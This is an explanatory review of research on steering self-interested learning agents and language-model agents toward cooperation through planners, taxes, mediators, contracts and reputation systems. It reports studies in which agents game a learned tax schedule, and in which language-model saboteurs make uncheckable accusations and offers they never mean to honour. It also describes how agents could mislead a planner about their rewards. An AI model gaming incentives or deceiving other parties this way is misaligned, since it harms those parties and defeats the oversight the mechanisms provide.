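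Learning agents respond to shared rewards. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained groups of seven in an orchard and a river world much like those in Guo and colleagues' experiment. They first let the agents learn selfishly, then gradually made them share more. In the orchard, the group's total harvest jumped from 295 to 540 apples when the fraction of its own reward each agent kept fell from 0.33 to 0.29. The threshold in the river world was slightly lower, between 0.25 and 0.29. One agent there cleaned full-time, picked no apples and relied on its share of everyone else's.

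The agents' starting point again affected the result. Agents that had learned each world alone, and so had no selfish group habits to undo, learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more than these thresholds. A group may therefore need to share less to prevent defection than to reverse it.

### When the planner can leave

After Baumann and colleagues switched off their planner, mutual cooperation remained near its peak only in the Stag Hunt. Cooperation survives only if it is an equilibrium of the original game and the agents are close enough to it for their own learning to keep them there. In the Stag Hunt above, that means cooperating more than half the time.

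A planner that keeps its promise to pay lone stag hunters spends nothing while the agents cooperate, and the payments restart automatically if some begin to defect. Zero spending is therefore not by itself a reason for the planner to leave. After it leaves, a run of bad luck can push cooperation below half, and the drop can become permanent.

The "original game" includes whatever memory the agents have. Retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so agents that learn to reciprocate under a temporary incentive might keep cooperating after it ends. Baumann and colleagues couldn't test this because their agents had no memory.

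A planner can also stop its bonuses but leave some other change in place. *Data sharing games* (2021) simulates a regulator that pays for cooperation during the first 500 of 1,000 rounds. When the regulator also taxed the players and redistributed the proceeds throughout, cooperation could continue after the bonuses ended. Without the tax, even high bonuses did not produce lasting cooperation. The tax probably sustained cooperation because it still affected the players' payoffs after the bonuses ended.

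### Newcomers who never met the planner

Real platforms keep gaining agents that the planner hasn't influenced. Juul, Kianercy and colleagues (2013), in *Replicator dynamics with turnover of players*, model a large population in which strategies that earn more spread, while naive newcomers steadily replace experienced players. For the Stag Hunt above, with a fraction *x* of players cooperating, their equation becomes

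$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(2x-1)+\chi\,(x_0-x)$$

The first term is learning, which favors cooperation once *x* exceeds ½. The second pulls the population towards the newcomers' cooperation rate, *x*₀, and χ measures how fast turnover is compared with learning. Suppose newcomers cooperate a quarter of the time, like Baumann and colleagues' untrained agents, and the planner leaves once cooperation is high. Solving the equation gives these results:

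| Turnover χ | Cooperation needed when the planner leaves | Where cooperation then settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | More than about 56% | About 91% |
| 0.2 | No level is enough | About 5% |

Cooperation can still hold at roughly 73% just below a turnover of about 0.19, but it collapses once turnover rises slightly above that threshold. Juul and colleagues found similarly abrupt changes in a coordination game between two populations. A planner that watched only the cooperation rate could easily mistake a population near this threshold for a stable one.

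The newcomers' habits matter as much as their number. If they cooperate 60% of the time on arrival, the learning term is positive at that level, so no rate of turnover can push an established population below 60%. Developers could therefore save a planner money by releasing agents that cooperate at first. Otherwise, the planner could pay only newcomers, and only until they have learned to cooperate, so its ongoing cost would depend on how many arrive. It would then have to stop experienced agents from re-registering under new names to collect the payment.

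Newcomers may also be greedy instead of naive. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), experimenters added a newcomer to groups of language-model agents that shared a resource, such as a fishery, and instructed it to make money even if no fish remained. The fishery still survived every run, but its efficiency fell from 91% to 68%. A shared pasture survived in 20% of runs without the newcomer and in none with it.

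## Planning when the world is larger and the learners are unknown

Baumann and colleagues' planner dealt with agents that had two actions and no memory. It had access to their payoffs and to the number that set each agent's behavior. Later researchers have usually dropped only one or two of these assumptions at a time.

### Many states and no model of the world

In a game like Guo and colleagues' river world, each agent takes many steps, and the value of cleaning depends on how dirty the water is and what the others are doing, so no table lists the payoffs. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner for such games. The planner's neural network takes in the state of the world and every agent's latest action, and outputs an incentive for each type of action.

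Training alternates between two loops. In the inner loop, the incentive rule stays fixed while the agents play, and each agent then takes a policy gradient step on its total reward. In the outer loop, the updated agents play again, and the planner uses this new play to estimate how a slightly different incentive rule would have changed welfare. If φ stands for the planner's adjustable numbers, θ̂ for an agent's numbers after its update, *J* for welfare and ψ for the cost of the incentives, the planner moves φ in the direction

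$$\sum_i \left(\nabla_\varphi\hat\theta_i\right)\left(\nabla_{\hat\theta_i}J\right)-\nabla_\varphi\psi$$

The two brackets mean the same as in Baumann and colleagues' rule. But their planner forecast welfare from the agents' old behavior, while this one measures it in games that the updated agents play and doesn't need to be given a model of the world.

Yang and colleagues' simplest test was a game called Escape Room. Each of five agents gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if two others pull a lever, and each of those two loses 1. The best possible total is therefore 28. Yang and colleagues subtract the rewards the planner gives out from this total, and each lever-puller needs slightly more than 1, so the best possible score is just under 26. Their planner scored about 26. With ten agents, five of them at the lever, it scored about 40, also close to the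 best possible.

These payments are small compared with what they achieve. By Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, they are also about as low as they can be, because an agent pulling the lever would otherwise gain 1 by letting go. That incentive to let go also means the planner can never stop paying.

A planner using ordinary reinforcement learning solved Escape Room in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as its tuning runs. Baumann and colleagues' method became numerically unstable when Yang and colleagues extended it to games with many states. In a two-agent game set around a river, Yang and colleagues' planner rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other picked apples. With the ordinary planner, both agents mostly went after the apples.

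However, the planner still needs access to each agent's parameters and gradients, because it repeats the agent's update to calculate how incentives affect that update. Yang and colleagues suggest that a planner could instead build a copy of each agent by imitating its behavior, but their experiments used the real parameters.

### A planner that sets taxes

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) has a planner set taxes in a simulated economy. Agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses, earning between 10 and 30 coins per house depending on their skill. In each of a game's ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets and divides the revenue equally among the agents, so it needs no outside money. Yang and colleagues, who also used this economy, note that it isn't known to be a social dilemma. The results are therefore better evidence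 about planning in a complicated world than about cooperation.

In one version, the planner aimed to maximize productivity multiplied by equality, and it beat a tax based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez by more than 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In a simpler economy where this was true, the learned taxes closely matched the formula. In the trading economy, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led it to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the poorer agents who sold them.

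The agents also learned to game the taxes by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on everything else. An agent that earns 160 coins a year pays 64 each year, or 128 over two years. If it earns 320 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays only 80. The planner's taxes encouraged this because its rates in the four-agent economy were highest on middle incomes. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income, so uneven earnings increase the tax bill.

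Welfare was still highest under the learned taxes, because the planner had trained with agents that were gaming them. This doesn't show that the taxes would still work if agents later found a new way to game them.

### When planner and learners adapt together

A planner learns from agents that were responding to its earlier incentives. By the time it acts on what it has learned, they may be behaving differently. The agents have a similar problem, because the planner keeps changing the rewards they are learning from.

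In Zheng and colleagues' economy, untrained agents could lose more from labor and taxes than they earned, which discouraged them from learning to work. A planner that started learning too early failed to improve, partly because the agents' poor play distorted its results. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for labor and then the taxes, which were random at first so that agents would learn to handle many rates. The planner started optimizing only after about 30 million steps. Its results still fluctuated widely early in training.

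In one run in the same economy, Yang and colleagues' planner quickly learned that heavy taxes on skilled agents made incomes more equal. Welfare peaked after about 1,300 games, but the skilled agents then worked less. Productivity fell until about game 8,900 and recovered between games 25,000 and 100,000. The planner made this mistake because it looked only one update ahead, and the gain in equality came well before the loss of output.

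The usual remedy is to make the planner much slower than the learners, so that it responds to settled behavior. Suppose a service wants agents to cut their requests by 1,000 a day. A fee of $1 would eventually achieve this, and a fee of $2 would eventually cut twice as many. Let *x* be the present cut in thousands and *p* the fee in dollars. Each day the agents close a fraction *a* of the gap between *x* and *p*, and the operator raises the fee by *k* times the remaining shortfall:

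$$x_{t+1}=x_t+a\,(p_t-x_t),\qquad p_{t+1}=p_t+k\,(1-x_t)$$

Starting from zero, the cut reaches its target without overshooting only if *k* is at most *a*/4. If the agents close a fifth of the gap each day, the fee can rise by at most 5 cents a day, and the cut takes about 46 days to come within 5% of the target. An operator that adjusts the fee ten times as fast pushes it up to $2.17, and the cut overshoots its target by 60% before both swing back. If *k* is 1 or more, the swings never die out.

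Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, describe an earlier method of this kind by Maheshwari and others, in which the learners converge quickly to a Nash equilibrium and the planner adjusts incentives more slowly. In their outer loop, Yang and colleagues instead update the planner once for every update of the agents. Ideally, they would let the agents settle before each change to the incentives, but this would take far too much data.

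Outside a simulation, the planner doesn't control how fast the agents learn. If the agents in the fee example adapted a tenth as fast, the operator would also have to slow down tenfold, and reaching the target would take more than a year. By then, vendors might have replaced the agents. The operator also can't start again with untrained agents after choosing a bad fee, the way researchers do between runs, and users who left because of the fee may not come back.

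Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure's *IQ-Flow* avoids predicting how agents learn. It uses records of play to estimate what each action is worth to the agent and to the group. Its planner then adjusts the incentives until the action that is best for the group is also best for the agent. In a two-player dilemma, this means making both greed and fear negative. Any competent learner should then cooperate, however it learns. Guresti and colleagues report that *IQ-Flow* outperforms Yang and colleagues' method in Escape Room and a two-agent river world. The planner needs access to the agents' rewards but not their parameters.

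### Finding out what agents want

The users' rewards are often private. Suppose an agent's cost from sending *x* requests, minus what it gains from them, is *bx*² − *cx*, and the planner charges *p* per request. The agent does best by choosing

$$x=\frac{c-p}{2b}$$

If it sends 2 requests when they are free, *b* and *c* could be 1 and 4, or 2 and 8. The planner needs to know which, because getting the agent to send only 1 request takes a price of 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. It can find out by charging 1 for a while, since the agent would then choose 1.5 in the first case and 1.75 in the second. (Treat requests as divisible, or count them in thousands.)

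Real observations contain errors. A planner that always charged its current best guess would soon see nearly the same response each time and learn little more about *b* and *c*. Vasileiou and colleagues' planner therefore charges random prices whenever it has too little information and its best guess otherwise, with random prices taking up a shrinking share of rounds. Regret here is the squared distance between the agents' actions and the planner's target, and its average over *t* rounds falls roughly as *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>. In 100 simulated runs with three agents, average regret fell at the predicted rate. But when the random prices varied too little, it barely fell during the simulation.

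Vasileiou and colleagues assume that no agent's costs depend on what the others do, which rules out a social dilemma among them. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its agents all affect a shared environment, like countries whose emissions add to the same pollution. At the start of each season, the planner announces taxes and subsidies based on its current estimates, plus a random part that shrinks over time. Only this random part has to fade, whereas the payments used to steer no-regret learners vanish as a whole.

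Zhang and colleagues prove that average welfare approaches the best possible and that the average net payment approaches zero. The proof also covers seasons that start where the last one ended, as they would in a real deployment, provided that the environment stays within bounds. The guaranteed speed depends heavily on *n*, the number of quantities needed to describe the environment. With the best rate of shrinking, the bound on the average welfare loss after *H* seasons falls roughly as

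$$H^{-1/(2n+1)}$$

Cutting this bound to a tenth of its value takes 1,000 times as many seasons if *n* is 1, and 100 billion times as many if *n* is 5. Actual losses may fall faster than the bound.

These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The planner must know exactly how actions change the environment, and the agents' costs must have a known mathematical form. The agents also play the exact equilibrium every season instead of learning, so the planner doesn't have to account for strategies that shift as agents learn.

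The agents also do not try to mislead the planner. In the request example, an agent with *b* = 2 could send 1.5 requests instead of 1.75 during the trial, so that the planner would infer that *b* = 1 and later charge it 2 instead of 4. Neither proof covers agents that look ahead in this way.

### Simple rules from a complicated planner

A planner can also influence cooperation by deciding how to divide a shared resource. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates 50 individuals linked in a network. Each has a local pool, and cooperators contribute to their own pool and their neighbors'. The pools grow, and the planner divides each one among its members. Individuals with too few resources can't contribute. Individuals tend to copy more successful neighbors.

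Equal shares reduced cooperation to nearly zero, since defectors received as much as contributors. Shares proportional to contributions kept cooperation at about 50%, but defectors received nothing and many became too poor ever to cooperate again. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one individual has everything, was about 0.65. A planner using a neural network designed for graphs raised cooperation to nearly 100% in networks with a few highly connected hubs, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Its training failed in all eight runs without examples from hand-written rules, but succeeded in seven of eight with the full set of examples.

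Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner's choices with a mixture of simple rules. When everyone had four neighbors, the mixture mostly rewarded contributions, but in the poorest neighborhoods about 40% of the weight went to equal shares. A defector in a pool of five therefore got about 8% of it instead of nothing, which could help it regain the ability to contribute. For networks with unequal numbers of neighbors, a second mixture also considered how well connected the pool's owner was. It let poorly connected owners keep more of their pool at some resource levels, and shared the pools of rich, well-connected owners more equally.

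The planner had trained on games of 200 steps. Oin and colleagues tested it on new networks for 20,000 steps, and in two of the four types of network, cooperation rose at first and then declined. The second mixture kept cooperation high in all four. A planner can do well in short games that always start afresh and still fail in a much longer game. The simple mixture is also easier for people to inspect. But its success depends on individuals who copy their neighbors by a fixed rule, and agents that learned to exploit the mixture might defeat it.

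### When the size of rewards changes

A well-chosen incentive can stop working when the stakes change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting gains a player 1, so a bonus of 2 for cooperating is enough to outweigh it. If every payoff becomes ten times as large, defecting gains 10 and the same bonus is too small.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) has agents give each other incentives that grow and shrink with the rewards, without a planner. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbors. Each neighbor subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference, which both agents use to adjust their rewards. Suppose Alice's agent keeps defecting against Bob's, so hers gets 4 and his gets 0. The difference is −4, which lowers her agent's reward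 to 0 and raises his to 4. Depending on what the other agent does, cooperating now yields 3 or 4, and defecting yields 0 or 1. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, these adjusted rewards are too, so cooperating still yields more.

Altmann and colleagues tested this in four games with two to twelve agents while rewards grew, shrank, jumped or oscillated. Cooperation was largely unaffected except when oscillation brought rewards close to zero, and then it soon recovered. A method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value did about as well when rewards stayed the same. When rewards changed, it continued to do well only in a twelve-agent orchard game with steadily growing rewards.

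A planner could likewise base its payments on differences in reward instead of fixing them in advance. It would then have to rely on what agents report, as Altmann and colleagues' method does. If the adjustments were real money, Bob's agent could report a lower average reward than it had received, and Alice's agent would owe it more.

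## Changing the rules of interaction instead of paying

The planners described so far change what agents earn. Baumann and colleagues suggested that a planner could instead change the actions agents can take, for example by giving them better ways to punish defectors. This may work especially well with language models, because they can read a new rule and work out how it affects them. Changing the available actions is therefore a useful test of premise 4, that steering carries over from toy learners to modern agents.

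### Four rules that make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four such rules. Its Prisoner's Dilemma has R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, so cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

**Repetition** has the same agents play each other again, so an agent that defects can expect retaliation. In this game, cooperating can be in an agent's interest if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. Tewolde and colleagues set the chance at 80%.

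**Reputation** works when agents change partners but can see what a new partner did before. If Alice's agent exploits Bob's, Carol's agent can punish it by defecting in the next round. But this defection goes on the record of Carol's agent too. Other agents will treat Carol's agent as a defector unless they can see that it was punishing one, so they also need to know what its partners had done before.

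**Mediation** lets agents delegate their choice to a third party, which follows a plan that everyone can read in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Alice's agent then gets these payoffs:

| Alice's agent | Bob's agent delegates | Bob's agent cooperates | Bob's agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
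| Cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when Bob's agent delegates too. By delegating, Alice's agent can in effect offer to cooperate without risking exploitation.

**Contracts** let agents agree beforehand on payments between themselves. Suppose each agent that cooperates collects 2 from the other. Cooperating then costs 1 and brings in 2, whatever the other agent does. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each agent keeps its payoff of 2 from the game. Baumann and colleagues' revenue-neutral planner also moved reward between agents, but with contracts the agents choose the terms themselves.

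### Outside parties without a budget

Each rule still needs somebody outside the game.

| Rule | Outside party | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The platform that matches agents | Let the same agents meet again and recognize each other |
| Reputation | A record keeper | Show new partners what an agent has done |
| Mediation | The mediator | Act for agents that delegate, and stick to its plan |
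| Contracts | An enforcer | See who cooperated, and move rewards between the signatories |

None of these parties adds any reward of its own, so none needs a budget. They also leave agents free to play as they would have without the rule. A mediator has no influence if no agent delegates to it, whereas a planner with a budget can reward an agent that never agreed to anything.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four rules. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, then under each rule the players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium, even if that outcome wasn't an equilibrium of the original game. The new equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that players would be willing to carry out their threats. For repetition and reputation, another round must be likely enough, and reputation also needs the fuller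 record that includes partners' pasts.

However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every rule. If Bob's agent defects, Alice's agent gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so it has no reason to delegate. Similarly, if Bob's agent rejects a contract, it makes no difference whether Alice's agent accepts. So although the theorem shows that cooperation is possible, agents may not find it.

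A planner could solve this problem very cheaply by promising a small bonus to any agent that delegates alone. Delegating would then be strictly best whatever the other agent did, and the planner would owe nothing once both delegated. Without a mediator, securing cooperation in this game would cost 2 per round, according to Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula.

An outside party can also remove options. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) considers two people who each choose one of 13 language models to bargain for them. Using data on how these models fared against each other, Madmon and Tennenholtz calculate that limiting both people to newer Gemini models would raise their combined payoff by about 11%. If an older Gemini model stayed on the list, both people might choose it and end up worse off than with no limit. Recommending particular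 pairs of models and giving vouchers to people who follow the advice would raise the combined payoff by about 30%, but the vouchers would cost about 10% of the original payoff. These figures assume that people reach the predicted equilibrium.

### Six models, four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested their rules on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, which they count as separate models. They told every agent to maximize its own points and ran every combination of models three times. The agents made over 50,000 decisions in all.

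Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played three other games:

- In a three-player public goods game, contributions grow by half before the players split them equally.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
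- In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

For mediation and contracts, the agents also had to design the terms. Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and they all voted for any proposals they approved of. They then played under the winning proposal, though each could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

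The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when all agents defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate. The scores for single games were converted to this scale from the published payoffs.

| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
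| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a rule, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Every rule increased cooperation, but by very different amounts. Under all the rules, the agents' written reasoning mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by what would be stable in equilibrium, which suggests that they hadn't become more generous.

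Contracts were the only rule that worked well in all four games. Their advantage was largest in the public goods game, where each agent has two partners instead of one. Retaliation in a group also punishes players who cooperated, and mediation may require every agent to delegate. If each agent independently delegates 80% of the time, two agents both delegate 64% of the time, but all three delegate only 51% of the time.

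The last column comes from replicator dynamics, a calculation in which models that earn more than average grow as a share of the population. Selection removed the few cooperators when there was no rule, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it removed the models that cooperated badly, leaving nearly full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this calculation for reputation because agents change partners every round under that rule.

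No model changes its behavior in this calculation, so the scores don't show that a defector can learn to cooperate. The calculation also assumes that users switch to the agents that earn more, but participants in Project Deal didn't notice which agents got them better deals. The results are encouraging but incomplete evidence for premise 4. Rules from outside can get modern agents to cooperate, but these agents only read about the incentives, as in *GT-HarmBench*.

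### Some models gained at others' expense

The average for contracts hides large differences between models.

| Model | Score with mediation | Score with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.853 | 1.138 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.868 | 1.055 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.760 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.583 | 0.778 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.863 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o | 0.243 | 0.450 |

A score above 1 means a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. This can happen because contracts move reward between players. In the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, although full cooperation yields 1.5. Claude averaged 0.85, which is less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed. Claude's results varied widely between repetitions, but on average it would have done better without contracts. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes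 "overly nice" under this rule.

Selection reduced some of these advantages. In one simulation of the public goods game, Qwen fell from the second most successful model to the second least successful as the mix of models changed.

GPT-4o did badly with mediation for a different reason. It sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still randomized to stay unpredictable.

### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

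With mediation and contracts, a group needs only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time, so a model that designed poor contracts could still benefit from another model's better one. With repetition, each agent has to find its own strategy, and its partner has to find a compatible one.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the rules also differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a rule changes and use that to decide what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator, an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a record, predict what its partner will do, and consider how future partners will judge its response.

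The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. An agent therefore gained little by building a good record, which removes the reason to cooperate under this rule. The theorem depends on the fuller record, which should have helped agents tell punishment from exploitation, but agents cooperated less when they could see it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the shorter record, agents also earned less when further rounds were more likely, although reputation should have mattered more. Their average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%.

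Seeing a longer history can make agents cooperate less, even when partners stay the same. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see in repeated games of up to 500 rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, but in only 21% when it could see 80. Replacing the history with an equally long record of cooperation largely restored cooperation, so length alone wasn't the cause. In a long history, one early defection stays visible and can keep prompting retaliation. A platform might get more cooperation by showing only recent behavior, but this wouldn't make reputation work better in *CoopEval*, where agents in the main experiments already saw at most the last three rounds.

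A different kind of record might sustain cooperation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents decide whether to give resources to each other and can read public messages about how others have behaved. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), such gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read it before deciding. When a message calls someone a cheat, its readers get a judgment of that agent's record and don't have to interpret it themselves. Tewolde notes that *CoopEval* tested particular versions of each rule, and that its agents had no way to agree on a shared norm for judging records.

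### How the parties write a contract matters

The contracts in *CoopEval* had to cover only a few possible outcomes. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts in a longer game. Two agents cross a four-by-four board of colored squares, spending a chip of the matching color for each step. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue ones, so they often need each other's help. Each can promise to use its own chips for some of the other's steps, but can break that promise later.

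In one version, the agents negotiated a contract, a language model converted it into code, and the game enforced it. In another, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a language model judged at each step whether it applied. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with an ordinary-language one.

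Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average slightly too few to reach the goal. Agents with coded contracts made further deals to cover the rest. Agents with ordinary-language contracts made about half as many further deals, often because they believed their contract already covered what they needed. The outside party therefore has to make clear what the agents have agreed to, as well as enforce it.

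The coded contracts mainly helped weaker players. On boards where only one player could finish alone, the weaker player's score was 68% higher with a contract than without one, while the stronger player's didn't change significantly. A self-interested stronger player would have little reason to sign.

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove that some loss of welfare is unavoidable when contracts can't distinguish between all relevant events. Suppose Bob's agent promises to deliver parts by Friday, and the contract can't tell a storm from carelessness. A full penalty for late delivery would punish Bob for storms, but a smaller one would weaken the incentive to be careful. They recommend combining rules with agents that also care about others' welfare.

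### A market with saboteurs

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a wider set of rules in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each needed unit it consumed. Agents bartered, and could defect by taking goods without delivering their own.

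Each simulation lasted 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added saboteurs that always defected, four at round 51, four at round 101 and eight at round 151. By then, the saboteurs made up almost half the market. The table shows what the average honest agent earned over the whole simulation.

| Rule | How it works | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades for agents that delegate | 1,556 |
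| Network rewiring | Agents can drop trading partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program warns, fines and finally suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can talk and remember their partners | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents sign terms for a trade, with a penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 to bring a case against a defector | 852 |
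| Sanctions | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

The market functioned without any added rule because the agents met repeatedly and remembered each other, which gave them something like the repetition in *CoopEval*. Before the saboteurs arrived, the average honest agent earned 359 per 50 rounds with mediation and 318 without any rule. Afterwards, those earnings rose to 407 with mediation and fell to 283 without any rule.

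Contracts did worse than no rule, unlike in *CoopEval*, where agents voted once on a contract for the whole game. Here, agents had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each trade. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without a rule, and broke 21% of the contracts that came due. An honest agent gained little from a contract with a partner that would have delivered anyway.

The low scores for complaints and sanctions are harder to explain. Ng and Shen argue that agents were reluctant to pay to punish others. But if agents had ignored these options, they should have earned about as much as they did with no rule. Something else must have lowered their earnings, or the difference may partly reflect chance, since Ng and Shen ran each condition only once.

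They then tried to break mediation by replacing the simple saboteurs with language-model agents and improving their instructions over six versions. The strongest version reduced honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, to 1,350. These saboteurs mentioned real trades alongside accusations nobody could check, such as claiming that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also made attractive offers they never intended to honor.

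The market did not collapse, and honest agents were still better off with mediation than they had been with no rule against the simple saboteurs. However, the first version of the attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen think these saboteurs accidentally helped by trading more, but with single runs it's hard to know how much of either change the attack caused. They also didn't try these attacks on the other rules.

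### What agents should know about each other

An outside party can also change an interaction by deciding what information to reveal. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents bargained, exchanged resources and took part in auctions. Some knew only what the goods were worth to themselves. Others also received either the other side's exact values or partial information about them, such as a ranking.

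Knowing exact values often did harm in the auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. Suppose an item is worth $100 to Alice and costs Bob $40 to supply. If Bob's agent knows Alice's value, it may ask for $90. If Alice's agent knows Bob's cost, it may offer $50. If both do this, they fail to trade and lose a possible joint gain of $60. This resembles the game of Chicken, with each agent waiting for the other to give way.

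The table shows how much of the possible gain each model's agents achieved in the auctions.

| Model | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

When Erdogan and colleagues paired different models, exact values lowered the auction results for all six pairs they tried.

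The effect of disclosing exact values depended on the model and on how many kinds of resource the agents exchanged. With two kinds, disclosure reduced GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gain from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds, it improved results for nine of the ten models, probably because good trades were harder to find without exact values. A platform setting one disclosure rule for everyone would need to know which models its users were running and how complicated their trades were.

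Giving the exact values only to a mediator could avoid much of this problem. Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator that looked for the trade with the largest total gain, which both agents then had to accept. With exact values, the mediator came close to the best possible result in the same markets where agents negotiating directly had done better with rankings than with exact values.

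## When people are among the players

Part of Premise 4 is that steering carries over to people. Simple learners respond only to rewards, and language models respond mostly to what they read. People respond to both, but they also care about fairness and treat a machine differently from a person. A planner also can't practice on people for millions of rounds.

### A shared pool that players can empty

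Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner for a game about a common resource. Four players share a pool of 200 units. Each round, the planner divides the pool among them, and each player keeps part of their allocation as earnings and returns the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 or recover from zero. The players didn't know in advance that games would last 40 rounds.

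If the planner hands out the whole pool, players have to return 1/1.4 of it, or about 71%, to keep it the same size. From a full pool, they can together keep about 57 units a round, or almost 2,300 over the game. If they all keep everything in the first round, they get 200 units in total and the game ends.

Each unit that Alice returns adds 1.4 units to the pool. If the planner always divides the pool equally among the four players, she gets back only 0.35 of this, so she gains by keeping the unit and relying on the others. If the planner instead divides the pool in proportion to what each player last returned, she gets back the whole 1.4 as long as the pool is below its limit, so returning units is a good investment. But a player who returns nothing even once gets nothing in the next round, so has nothing to return and is out of the game for good.

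Oin and colleagues' simulated individuals ran into the same two problems, and so did people. Only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds with equal shares, compared with 60% with proportional shares, though never with all four players still taking part. With an even mixture of the two rules, all four players stayed in the game 30% of the time, and the pool ran out in the remaining games.

### Training on imitations of people

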